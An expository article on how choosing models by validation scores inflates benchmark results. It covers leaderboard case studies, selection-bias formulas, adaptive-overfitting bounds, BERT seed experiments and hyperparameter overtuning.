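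Some researchers argue that validation scores are the better basis for comparison. *Pre-Training Transformers as Energy-Based Cloze Models* (2020) reports GLUE validation scores in its main results and test scores in an appendix, because fine-tuned models vary a lot with the random seed and GLUE accepts one model per submission. Choosing that model by its validation score reduces the variation somewhat, but not enough to compare methods reliably. This is a good argument for averaging validation scores over many runs to find out which method works better on average. It applies only when all the methods have validation scores from comparable procedures, and it doesn't make those scores a good estimate of test performance.

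### Rankings on a text-to-SQL leaderboard

BIRD, a benchmark for turning ordinary questions into SQL database queries, publishes validation and test scores side by side for many independent systems. In the July 2024 version of BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, 37 of the 38 systems with both scores did better on the test set. Developers could tune on the validation set without limit, so selection bias should have inflated the validation scores. The differences between the two sets outweighed any such inflation.

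Errors in the answer key are one such difference. BIRD's organisers corrected the validation set in September 2023, and GPT-4's score on it rose from 46.35% to 49.15%. The 2024 leaderboard still listed the old score alongside those of newer systems, whose developers could have used the corrected questions.

Systems that score well on validation data mostly score well on test data too, with some large exceptions. The system GRA-SQL led another, Sense, by 62.58% to 55.48% on validation data but trailed it by 63.22% to 63.39% on test data. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether GRA-SQL's developers had tuned more heavily on the validation questions or those questions happened to suit it.

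Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, compared the validation and test rankings of the 30 systems with the best test scores at the time. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems in the same order on both lists minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.664, so about 83% of pairs were in the same order, ignoring ties. That is fairly good agreement among systems that are all close to the top.

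But the rankings may agree partly because both sets contain the same kinds of error. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 37% of the validation set's reference answers are wrong, even after further corrections in November 2025. They calculated that a system must lead by about 5.1 points for us to be 95% confident that correcting the answers would not reverse the lead. The top validation system led each of the next 20 by less than that. Their model predicts a tau of 0.41 if the test set were clean and independent, well below the observed 0.664.

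The 5.1-point threshold is probably too strict, because it assumes that each correction moves two competing systems in opposite directions by the largest possible amount. Similar systems will often gain or lose together. Zhou and colleagues call their analysis conservative and list overestimated noise as one possible explanation for the high tau. If they did overestimate it, the leaderboard is more reliable than their calculation suggests. Either way, agreement between validation and test rankings shows only that the two sets favor similar systems, possibly because both reward the same mistakes.

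### Choosing among 300 candidates with 504 videos

ChildSafeAds, a 2026 competition about advertising in YouTube videos for children and teenagers, shows that a small validation set can reveal little about which of many similar systems is best. *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,353 videos for training, 504 for validation and 503 for testing, with no channel in more than one set. For each video, systems must identify the type of thing on offer (such as physical goods or digital services), the product categories and any possible legal problems.

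In *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), one of the strongest teams, measured how stable their own validation rankings were. They split the validation videos into two halves with no channels in common and scored 300 candidate systems on each half. Each candidate combined the votes of several models. If the validation set could identify the best candidates, those that did well on one half should also have done well on the other.

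| Subtask | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Type of offer | 0.06 |
| Product category | 0.03 |
| Possible legal problems | 0.37 |

On the first two subtasks, a candidate's rank on one half barely predicted its rank on the other. The best candidate for type of offer on one half scored 0.267 lower on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

These correlations somewhat understate the usefulness of the whole set, because each half has only about 250 videos. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the effect of doubling a test's length, would raise them to roughly 0.11, 0.06 and 0.54. The candidates were also probably similar in quality, which makes any ranking of them unstable. The set may still be able to distinguish a good system from a poor one, even if it can't separate 300 good ones.

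The scoring rule adds to the instability because it computes an F1 score for each label and gives every label's score equal weight in the average, however rare the label is. For type of offer, 248 validation videos have the label "digital content or services" and 14 have "no identifiable offer", so a few mistakes on those 14 can move a candidate a long way up or down.

Steigerwald and colleagues chose most of their systems by cross-validation, in which a model trains repeatedly on part of the training data and is scored on the rest. In their third submission, however, they chose the system for type of offer by its validation score. It was their best system on the validation set but their worst on the test set, where it scored 0.534 and the others scored 0.594, 0.621 and 0.646. They treat this as confirmation that the validation set was a poor guide. But this is only one case, and the low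 score could also have come from the voting rule, which they changed in the same submission so that rare labels could win with fewer votes.

A single test video may explain why all the team's test scores on this subtask were so low. It is the only video in the validation and test sets with the label "other", and the average includes only labels that occur in the correct answers or the predictions. A system that scores 0.80 on each of the remaining four labels and never predicts "other" would therefore score 0.80 on the validation set but 4 × 0.80 / 5 = 0.64 on the test set, where "other" counts as zero. The team's cross-validation scores for type of offer were around 0.8, and its best test score was 0.646. "Other" occurs only twice in the training data, so at least three of the five cross-validation parts contained no example of it. The averaging rule could therefore account for most of the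 drop, with little or no overfitting.

Steigerwald and colleagues saw each submission's test score before making the next one, and their final entry combined their best-scoring test predictions for each subtask. Its test score therefore also reflects selection, though from only four submissions.

Another team's validation ranking also failed to hold. Bertaglia and colleagues report that two of its submissions beat its eventual system on validation data but lost to it on the test set. They advise caution about small differences throughout the competition, partly because the labels are uncertain. A language model produced the labels, and when a second model labelled the validation videos, the two agreed on the full set of legal problems for only 44.4% of the videos.

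A developer choosing between systems for one subtask needs the correlation between validation and test scores within that subtask, which can differ greatly from the correlation across subtasks. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes the same Nürnberg team's results in another 2026 competition, on harmful posts in German social media. It reports a correlation of 0.95 between cross-validation and test scores over 24 results from four subtasks, but a high overall correlation can arise simply because some subtasks are harder than others on both kinds of data. Within one subtask the correlation was −0.61, because the submissions that had the highest cross-validation scores had gained on rare labels and lost those gains on the test set.

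### Fifty lesions against 725

Organisers sometimes warn entrants about this problem before they choose. *The ULS23 Challenge* (2024) describes a competition to outline tumours and other lesions in CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. The test set has 725 lesions, but the validation set behind the development leaderboard had only 50. A week before the deadline, an organiser posting as MJJdG (2024) warned in *On Utilizing the Development Leaderboard for Model Development* that there might be a "shake-up" in the final ranking, because 50 lesions could not represent all the types and sizes in the test set.

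The organiser added that a model with a lead of 0.005 "could just be overfitting to the validation set". The score, Dice, measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Improving one outline from 0.50 to 0.75 raises the average by 0.005 if there are 50 lesions, but by about 0.0003 if there are 725.

Each entrant could make only one successful test submission, so nobody could use test scores to check a choice based on the leaderboard. MJJdG advised entrants to hold out part of the training data and test their models on that as well.

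## How far choosing the best validation score can inflate it

Small validation sets also inflate the best of several scores more than large ones do. Standard statistics gives the average size of this inflation.

### The best of k equally good models

Suppose a researcher trains $k$ versions of a system, and each would answer a share $p$ of all possible questions correctly. On a validation set of $n$ questions, each version's score varies around $p$ with a standard error of

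$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Each version's score is roughly normally distributed, so we can write it as $s_i = p + \sigma Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). If the versions make errors independently, the best score exceeds $p$ by $m_k\sigma$ on average, where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal variables.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where people choose the option with the highest estimated value. In its example of three equally good options, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, the highest estimate is too high by $m_3 \approx 0.85$ standard errors on average.

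Versions of one system don't make independent errors, because they tend to find the same questions easy. If a validation set happens to contain many easy questions, all their scores rise together. Let $r$ be the correlation between two versions' errors, and split each version's luck into a shared part $Z_0$ and a private part $Z_i$:

$$s_i = p + \sigma\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-r}\,Z_i\right).$$

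The shared part adds the same amount to every score, so it can't affect which version wins, and it averages zero. Only private luck helps a version to win, so the selection bias is

$$m_k\,\sqrt{1-r}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

On RTE, with 277 validation questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 2.75 points. The best score among 20 versions is on average 5.1 points too high if errors are independent, and 2.3 points too high if $r = 0.8$. On MNLI, with about 9,800 questions and an accuracy of 86%, the standard error is 0.35 points, and the inflation is 0.65 points if errors are independent and 0.29 points if $r = 0.8$.

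| Versions tried | $m_k$ | RTE, independent | RTE, $r = 0.8$ | MNLI, independent | MNLI, $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 1.14 | 0.51 |

The size of the validation set matters more than the number of attempts. Inflation less than doubles when going from 20 versions to 1,000, but it is about eight times as large on RTE as on MNLI. The table also shows how unequal effort distorts comparisons. At $r = 0.8$, a group that reports the best of 20 versions gains 0.9 points on RTE and 0.1 on MNLI over an equally good rival that reports the best of five.

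A researcher can estimate $r$ from how often two versions disagree, meaning that one is right and the other wrong. For two versions with accuracy $p$, the disagreement rate is $d = 2p(1-p)(1-r)$, so the selection bias is $m_k\sqrt{d/2n}$. In the RTE example, $r = 0.8$ means that two versions disagree on about 23 of the 277 questions.

Real models may be less alike than that. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that pairs agreed on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Given the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, this implies that $r$ is about 0.6. In the same paper, 20 models from an automated design search on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, agreed on 97.5% of images. Their accuracy was 96.8%, so $r$ is again about 0.6. At that value, the best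 of 20 scores on RTE would be about 3.3 points too high. Copies of one model that differ only in their random seed could be more alike or less alike than these models.

### When some models really are better

Luck has most influence when all the versions are equally good. Suppose instead that there are two, and that one is truly better by $\Delta$. Let $\tau = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$ be the standard deviation of the difference in their luck. The winner's luck equals the weaker version's luck, which averages zero, plus the difference in luck whenever the better version wins. Averaging that difference over the cases in which the better version wins gives a selection bias of

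$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\Delta^2/2\tau^2}.$$

On RTE with $r = 0.8$, the expected inflation is 0.69 points if the two versions are equally good, 0.36 if one is truly two points better, and 0.01 if it is five points better. Smith and Winkler (2007) likewise report, in a correction to their paper's simulation results, that the expected disappointment falls as the options' true values move apart. A search over 20 settings, 15 of them clearly bad, therefore inflates the winning score about as much as a search over the other five.

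When the versions truly differ in accuracy, choosing by validation score also helps to find a better one. If their true accuracies vary with variance $v$, and private luck has variance $e^2 = \sigma^2(1-r)$, the winner's score is on average $m_k\sqrt{v+e^2}$ above the mean. A share $e^2/(v+e^2)$ of that lead is luck, and the rest is real. Suppose the true accuracies of 20 versions on RTE have a standard deviation of two points, with $r = 0.8$. The winner then leads the average version by 4.4 points on average. The researcher is right to choose it, because 3.2 of those points are real, but the other 1.2 are luck and inflate its score.

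Noise also leads to worse choices. If the researcher could measure each version perfectly, the best of the 20 would be 3.7 points better than the average, so choosing with the small validation set loses half a point of real accuracy. Cawley and Talbot (2010) argue more generally in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that low variance in a selection score is at least as important as lack of bias.

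### A guarantee for models fixed in advance

The formulas above give averages, and in a single study luck can be much greater. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often. For one model chosen without reference to the validation set, the probability that its score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The probability that at least one of $k$ models is wrong by that much can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine the two:

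$$\Pr(\text{some score is wrong by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a margin of $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(40k)/2n}$. For 20 models, this is 11 points on RTE and 1.8 on MNLI. These margins are much larger than the average inflation because they cover all 20 scores at once, in 95% of cases, whatever the models' accuracy. They grow slowly with the number of models, reaching only 2.6 points on MNLI for 20,000 models.

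The bound is also conservative. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, it allows about 550 models if every score must be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Mania and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality with exact probabilities for models that are 75.6% accurate, which raised the number to 257,397.

The bound fails once earlier scores guide the choice of later models, but Hardt and Recht explain how to recover a weaker one. Imagine writing down in advance what a researcher would try next after every possible score. The first model can get any of $n+1$ scores, each of which leads to a second model, which can again get any of $n+1$ scores, and so on. This tree of possible models is enormous, but it doesn't depend on the validation data, so the union bound applies to everything in it. The margin becomes roughly

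$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log(n+1)}{n}}.$$

The margin now depends on the number of models itself, where before it depended only on the logarithm of that number. For 20 models, the 95% margin rises from 11 to 45 points on RTE and from 1.8 to 9.5 on MNLI. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) points out that a researcher could get an error of the same order by splitting the data into $k$ pieces and using each piece once. On RTE, this would mean testing each of the 20 models on about 14 questions.

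### How random guesses can score 66%

A weak guarantee doesn't prove that anything will go wrong, but Blum and Hardt give a simple procedure for getting a good score on a task without knowing anything about it. The procedure works on a test set of $n$ questions with two possible answers each, even if the answers are hidden. A slightly stronger version goes as follows.

1. The entrant submits $k$ lists of random answers. Their scores vary around one half with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$.
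2. If a list scores below half, the entrant reverses all its answers, which turns a score of 49% into 51%. Every list is now at least slightly better than chance. The average advantage is $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, or 0.7 points for 3,000 questions.
3. The entrant answers each question by a majority vote of the $k$ lists.

On any one question, each list is right with probability $\frac12 + \gamma$, almost independently of the others. The number of correct votes therefore exceeds $k/2$ by $k\gamma$ on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k}/2$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that the majority is right is about

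$$\Phi\left(2\gamma\sqrt{k}\right) \approx \frac12 + \frac{2\gamma\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

This version reverses the lists that score below half, whereas Blum and Hardt discard them. Discarding them leaves half as many votes and reduces the constant from $1/\pi \approx 0.32$ to about 0.23.

RTE's hidden test set has 3,000 questions with two possible answers. SuperGLUE's limit of six submissions a month allows 72 lists in a year, enough for a final score of about 55%. GLUE's original limit of two a day allows 730 lists, enough for about 66%. On new questions the same method would still score 50%. Rounding the scores would hardly help, because Blum and Hardt's proof holds even when each reported score is wrong by up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.8 points here.

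They also simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The combined answers scored well above chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

Nobody would follow this procedure by accident, but a determined cheat could inflate the score further. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give more weight to lists whose scores are further from chance. By the same kind of calculation as above, this would raise the 66% to about 69%. They also cite older mathematical results on how to recover every answer exactly from a number of scores that grows only as $n/\log n$.

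A submission limit slows all these methods down, but it can't protect a public validation set, because anyone can read the answers from the file and score 100% without any trials.

Choosing parts of a model by their scores can have a similar effect to the voting procedure, even when nobody intends to cheat. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016), Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues shuffled the correct answers so that there was nothing to learn, then chose input features by their leaderboard scores. As they added more of these features, the error fell on the leaderboard data but rose on the final data.

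### Why ordinary research may overfit less

The way researchers choose models inflates scores far less than voting on random guesses does, and theorists have tried to explain why. Blum and Hardt suggest that many researchers check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best. Each check reveals very little about the held-out data, and a score can clearly improve only a limited number of times before it reaches 100%. Their leaderboard design, the Ladder, uses the same reasoning and reports a new score only when it is clearly better. However, the argument doesn't cover researchers who keep any setting that adds a few tenths of a point, as many do.

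### Similar models

Mania and colleagues argue that similarity between models protects a test set, because chance raises or lowers the scores of models together when they make the same errors. They calculate that about four times as many ImageNet models can have scores within one point of their true accuracy if every pair agrees on at least 85% of images. This gain is small because the margin depends only on the logarithm of the number of models. Allowing four times as many models is about equivalent to narrowing the margin from 1 point to 0.95.

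Mania and colleagues reach a far higher number, 100 million models, by assuming that every image is either easy, so that all models get it right, or hard, so that models make errors on it independently. Their own data don't fit this assumption. Given the measured accuracy and agreement, it implies that all 66 models should be right on about 65% of images and all wrong on almost none, but they were all right on 27.8% and all wrong on 4.7%. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption isn't exactly true. They expect the shared errors on hard images to make the real position even better, which is plausible but unproved.

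Both calculations are for models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues also have a theorem for models chosen in response to earlier scores, but its condition is much harder to meet. For 100 models and 50,000 images, one form of the theorem requires a limited collection of reference models, such that every model the researcher might have tried agrees with at least one of them on about 98.5% of images. This includes models the researcher would have built if earlier scores had been different, so nobody can check the condition directly. Even if it holds, the guaranteed margin is more than nine points.

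Similarity between models reduces inflation, as the factor $\sqrt{1-r}$ shows. At the measured $r$ of about 0.6, it removes a little over a third of the selection bias for models fixed in advance. But all of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and Mania and colleagues leave open whether models for other tasks are as similar.

### Many possible answers

The voting procedure works because reversing a wrong answer makes it right when there are only two possible answers, whereas ruling out one of 1,000 still leaves 999. Feldman and colleagues prove that overfitting by a given amount takes at least about $m/2$ times as many submissions with $m$ classes as with two. The result holds when the submitter has no prior knowledge of the labels and makes far fewer than $n/m$ submissions.

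Real researchers do have prior knowledge, because they start with a good model. Feldman and colleagues therefore tried to overfit ImageNet's 50,000 validation images starting from a model with 75.1% accuracy, using 5,200 scores each time. They gained 0.42 points when they used the model's predictions only as a rough guide to the labels. They gained 1.44 points by concentrating on the 10,000 images about which the model was least confident, and 3.0 points by also considering only its top two answers for each image, which reduced the problem from 1,000 classes to two.

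On a two-class set of the same size, the majority vote would gain about ten points from 5,200 scores. So having many classes seems to protect ImageNet, even from someone with a good model who is trying to overfit. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, object that the theory relies on an unnatural distribution of labels and that its relevance to real datasets is unclear. The ImageNet experiment partly addresses this objection, though it tests only the attacks that Feldman and colleagues thought of. The argument gives little reason to expect similar protection for the language tasks in GLUE, since RTE has two classes and MNLI has three.

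### Limited memory

A researcher has to combine information from many earlier scores to overfit badly. Zrnic and Hardt prove much better guarantees against overfitting for two kinds of researcher who can't do this. "Progressive" researchers gradually forget old results, and "conservative" researchers pay less and less attention to new ones.

For a progressive researcher, a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how much of an old difference in knowledge remains after each new result. After $t$ scores, the margin is on the order of $\sqrt{K\log t/n}$, where $K$ is roughly the number of recent results that still matter and does not grow with $t$. Ignoring constants, $K$ is about 1 for $\lambda = 0.5$, 22 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and 460 for $\lambda = 0.99$. A researcher with a small $\lambda$ could therefore use a validation set thousands of times with little loss.

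The result depends on how forgetting is defined. Zrnic and Hardt show that seeing only the last few results is not enough to limit overfitting, because a researcher can carry older information forward in the design of each new model. The researcher's memory must also have limited precision. If it can store arbitrarily small differences, the researcher can keep old results in ever smaller decimal places and overfit as much as someone who remembers everything. For conservative researchers, the proof also requires the operator to add random noise to the scores, which a researcher who computes validation scores locally has no reason to do.

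These conditions fit some automatic training procedures better than they fit research groups. A group keeps its code, its best settings and often a log of every run, and other groups copy what worked. Arora and Zhang call the short-memory hypothesis interesting but "ultimately untestable", and add that it gives no guidance on how to notice overfitting.

### Short descriptions

Arora and Zhang estimate how much information about the test set the finished model could contain. They consider an expert who knows everything discovered before the test set was created and nothing discovered since. If a message of $b$ bits is enough for this expert to reproduce the model, the model is one of at most $2^b$ that such messages could describe. The expert's knowledge doesn't depend on the test set, so the union bound applies to all of these models, and the margin is of the order of $\sqrt{b/n}$. This holds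 however many other models researchers tried and however they used the scores.

The message can be short even for a model with millions of parameters, because the expert has the training data and can train the model from a new random start. The message needs to describe only the design and the training method. For the image classifier ResNet-152, Arora and Zhang estimate between 426 and 1,032 bits, about as much information as a few sentences to a paragraph of English. ResNet-152's measured error on ImageNet's validation set is 4.49%, counting an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's top five. Their theorem implies with 95% confidence that its true error is at most 7.4% to 9.5%, depending on how they count the bits. Overfitting therefore lowered the measured error by at most three to five percentage points, and possibly by close to zero.

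The result depends on what the expert is assumed to know already. The range is wide partly because Arora and Zhang weren't sure whether this test set had influenced the design of AlexNet, an important earlier model. If the expert already knows AlexNet, the description of ResNet-152 shrinks from 729 bits to 426 by one way of counting, and from 1,032 to 556 by another.

The description must also work for most random starting points, so it doesn't cover a score that came from one lucky seed. Covering that score would require adding the seed to the description. Specifying one of 20 seeds takes only 4.3 more bits, which would barely change the limit for ImageNet.

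Researchers have since tested the idea of short descriptions in a 2026 experiment with AI agents. The idea's main weakness for GLUE is that the validation sets are too small. For a model with a measured error of 14% on MNLI and a description as short as ResNet-152's shortest, the theorem guarantees only that the true error is below about 25%. On RTE's 277 questions, a description of that length gives no useful limit on the true error.

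## Experiments with random seeds and hyperparameter tuning

The formulas for selection bias depend on how much the competing versions of a system really differ, which can't be derived from theory. Researchers have measured this by training the same models hundreds or thousands of times, changing the random seed, the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), or both between runs.

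### BERT with hundreds of random seeds

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the larger BERT model 625 times on each of three small GLUE tasks (MRPC, RTE and CoLA) and 225 times on a larger one, SST. They kept the hyperparameters fixed and varied only two random seeds. One seed determined the starting values of the final layer, which holds about 2,000 of the model's 340 million parameters. The other determined the order of the training examples. They tried every combination of 25 values of each seed, or 15 values of each on SST.

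They then compared their best validation scores with scores for the same model in two earlier papers.

| BERT, validation score | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues (2018) | 90.7 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 92.5 |
| *RoBERTa* (2019) | 88.0 | 70.4 | 60.6 | 93.2 |
| Best run of Dodge and colleagues | 91.4 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 95.1 |

BERT's best run gained about seven points on RTE and at least five on CoLA. Dodge and colleagues also list it ahead of RoBERTa, a newer model, on MRPC. That comparison is very uneven, because RoBERTa's score is the median of five runs and BERT's is the best of 625. They acknowledge this and warn that comparing models only by their reported scores can mislead.

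However, lucky seeds can't explain all of these gains. On SST, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.28 points, so the best of 225 runs should be about 0.8 points above the average run. The average run must therefore have scored about 94.3, already a point above both earlier papers. Dodge and colleagues say they used the same experimental setup as those papers, but something else must have helped, perhaps a difference in code or more frequent validation checks during training.

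### The expected best score

Dodge and colleagues plot expected validation performance, a measure Dodge and others introduced in 2019, to show how the best score depends on the number of attempts. For each number of runs $x$, the curve gives the average validation score of the best of $x$ runs.

Nobody has to repeat the whole experiment to estimate this. Suppose a researcher has $N$ scores, sorted from lowest ($v_1$) to highest ($v_N$), and imagine drawing $x$ of them at random, with repeats allowed. All $x$ draws are among the lowest $i$ scores with probability $(i/N)^x$. The expected highest draw is therefore

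$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^x - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^x\right].$$

If a method's five runs have validation accuracies of 79%, 80%, 80%, 81% and 85%, its curve of expected best accuracy starts at the mean, 81.0%, for one run and rises to 82.0% for two runs and 83.6% for five. The last figure is below 85% because five random draws with replacement miss the best run about a third of the time. Readers can use these curves to compare two methods at the same number of runs, even if one research group trained many more models than the other.

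On all four tasks, the curve was still rising at the largest number of runs. It was also higher when Dodge and colleagues checked the validation score ten times per epoch than when they checked it once per epoch or only at the end. They recommend frequent checks, which help to find a good checkpoint. But ten checks in each of three epochs, over 625 runs, give 18,750 validation scores to choose from, which also makes it more likely that the best score is high partly by chance.

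### Better runs or better luck

Dodge and colleagues reported no test scores, so their experiment can't separate selection bias from real differences between runs.

Some of the differences were certainly real. On the three small tasks, training sometimes diverged, and the model then scored about as well as if it always gave the most common answer, which would score 53% on RTE. Training several models and discarding the failures produces a model that is also better on new questions.

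These failures could account for nearly all of the variation on RTE, where the standard deviation was 6.9 points. If one run in five scored 53% and the rest scored exactly 70%, the standard deviation would be 6.8 points. The large variation therefore doesn't show that the successful runs differed much from one another.

Luck could also have raised the best RTE score by roughly four to five points. This estimate comes from the best-of-k formula and assumes that all 625 runs were equally good and that their errors had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. But Phang and colleagues' score of 70.0 was already the best of 20 runs, so by the same estimate it would include two or three points of luck. Going from 20 runs to 625 would therefore explain only about two of the seven points gained.

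Some evidence suggests that certain seeds are better than others. The final-layer starting values from seed 12 gave the best results on both CoLA and RTE, the second best on MRPC and the third best on SST. Each task has its own validation questions, so luck with one set would not carry over to another.

The paper's significance tests are weaker evidence. Dodge and colleagues compared the best and worst seeds on each task and found a significant difference at the 5% level every time. But 25 seeds form 300 pairs, and about 15 of those would differ significantly by chance. Picking the two extremes and then testing them is another case of selection bias.

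### Validation and test scores for 36,000 models

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* reports test scores, which Dodge and colleagues lacked, for three of the same tasks. Because GLUE's test answers are hidden, the researchers pooled the labelled data for RTE, MRPC and CoLA and repeatedly split each pool at random into training, validation and test sets. They also used two image-style tasks, CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, the latter a small benchmark for controlled experiments.

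For each random split, the researchers trained 30 versions of each of eight models, with random hyperparameters and seeds. They picked the version with the best validation score and the version with the best test score, then compared the two versions' test scores. Selection inflates only the second version's test score, because that version was picked using the test set. If the validation and test sets are the same size, both versions should do about equally well on new questions, so the difference between their test scores measures selection bias.

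The researchers did this with 30 splits per task, training 36,000 models in total. The table gives averages over the eight models, in percentage points.

| Task | Inflation from selection | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| MRPC | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| MNIST-1D | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| CoLA | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the researchers also scored the selected versions on 2,000 newly collected images. The two kinds of selected version did about equally well on these images, as we'd expect if the extra tenth of a point was luck.

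The paper calls the inflation mild because it was smaller than the standard deviation between runs for 35 of the 40 combinations of model and task. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because averaging over 30 runs would reduce the random variation on RTE from 2.3 points to about 0.4 but leave the 1.8 points of inflation.

The results on rankings are more useful to someone reading published validation scores. When the researchers selected every model on the test set, the average ranking of the eight models stayed the same on three tasks, and two adjacent models swapped places on each of the other two. When only one model had this advantage, it overtook a rival that was really better in 18 of the 40 combinations.

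A benchmark uses only one split, however, and individual splits were less stable than the averages. Selecting all eight models on the test set reversed the order of an average of 2.5 of their 28 pairs on RTE and 3.6 on MRPC. Switching to a different random split, without any selection on test data, reversed more pairs, 5.2 on RTE and 7.2 on MRPC. So when every group tunes equally hard on the reported data, the tuning affects rankings less than the choice of questions in the benchmark does.

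Each of the eight models had 30 attempts, whereas the number of attempts is usually much less equal when models are compared between papers. The hyperparameters were also chosen at random, so earlier scores never guided later choices.

### When more tuning leads to a worse choice

An inflated score is tolerable if the chosen version is still the best one. It is worse if the search replaces a good version with a bad one, which Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed can happen. In their experiments with synthetic data, the validation score kept improving while performance on test data declined. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025), the 2010 paper had only limited evidence of this from real data and did not formally define the effect or measure how common it was.

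Schneider and colleagues call the effect overtuning. At any point in a search, the leader is the setting with the highest validation score so far. Overtuning occurs when the current leader is truly worse than an earlier leader. If $a_t$ is the true accuracy of the leader after $t$ attempts, the amount of overtuning is

$$\max_{s \le t} a_s - a_t.$$

This invented search has four attempts, and all figures are in percentage points. The last two columns describe the leader after each attempt, using true accuracy in place of the test score.

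| Attempt | Validation score | True accuracy | Leader | Validation–test gap | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | Setting 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 76 | 74 | Setting 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 75 | Setting 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 78 | 72 | Setting 4 | 6 | 2 |

After the second attempt, the leading setting's score is two points above its true accuracy, but switching to it was the right decision, so a gap between score and true accuracy can exist without any overtuning. After the fourth, the researcher has switched from a setting with a true accuracy of 74% to one with 72%, and would have done better to stop earlier. Setting 3 has the highest true accuracy, but it never had the highest score, so it doesn't count towards overtuning. Schneider and colleagues use a separate measure, test regret, for the distance from the best setting tried, which is three points here.

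Schneider and colleagues also report relative overtuning, which is overtuning as a share of the improvement the search had found, and they call values above 1 severe. In the example, the best leader was four points better than the first setting, and the search ended two points below that leader, so relative overtuning is 2/4 = 0.5. If setting 4 had a true accuracy of 69%, relative overtuning would be 5/4 = 1.25, and the researcher would have done better to keep the first setting.

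### How often overtuning occurs

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs, mostly for models trained on tabular data. All the runs used random search or a fixed grid. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and about 10% had severe overtuning. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in about 70% of the runs.

These percentages leave out the roughly 38.5% of runs in which the test score never improved by more than 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point, for accuracy) over the first setting. Schneider and colleagues excluded these runs because relative overtuning divides by that improvement, so it is unstable or undefined when the improvement is close to zero.

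The exclusion is reasonable, but it means we can't say how often tuning did harm overall. If the first setting was the best leader, any later leader was worse. The share of all runs that ended with a worse setting than they started with could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the excluded runs did, to 45%, if all of them did.

Overtuning also varied widely between collections. The FCNet collection had almost none, while in two others more than half of the runs had some overtuning and more than 15% had severe overtuning. Since the collections differ greatly in size, the overall figure of 60% depends on which ones contributed the most runs.

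Measurement error probably inflates the apparent frequency of overtuning. Schneider and colleagues had to estimate true performance from finite test sets. If two leaders are equally good, the earlier one will sometimes have the higher test score by luck, which looks like a small amount of overtuning.

### Data, metrics and learning algorithms

To examine the causes more closely, Schneider and colleagues used 14,400 random searches from one of the collections, each with 500 settings. These searches covered every combination of four learning algorithms, three metrics, three dataset sizes and four ways of computing the validation score, on ten two-class tasks. The researchers fitted one model to predict whether any overtuning would occur and another to predict its relative size when it did. The figures below, calculated from the models' coefficients, are the factors by which each change multiplies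 the odds of overtuning and its relative size.

| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative size when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples, not 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Repeated cross-validation, not one validation split | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
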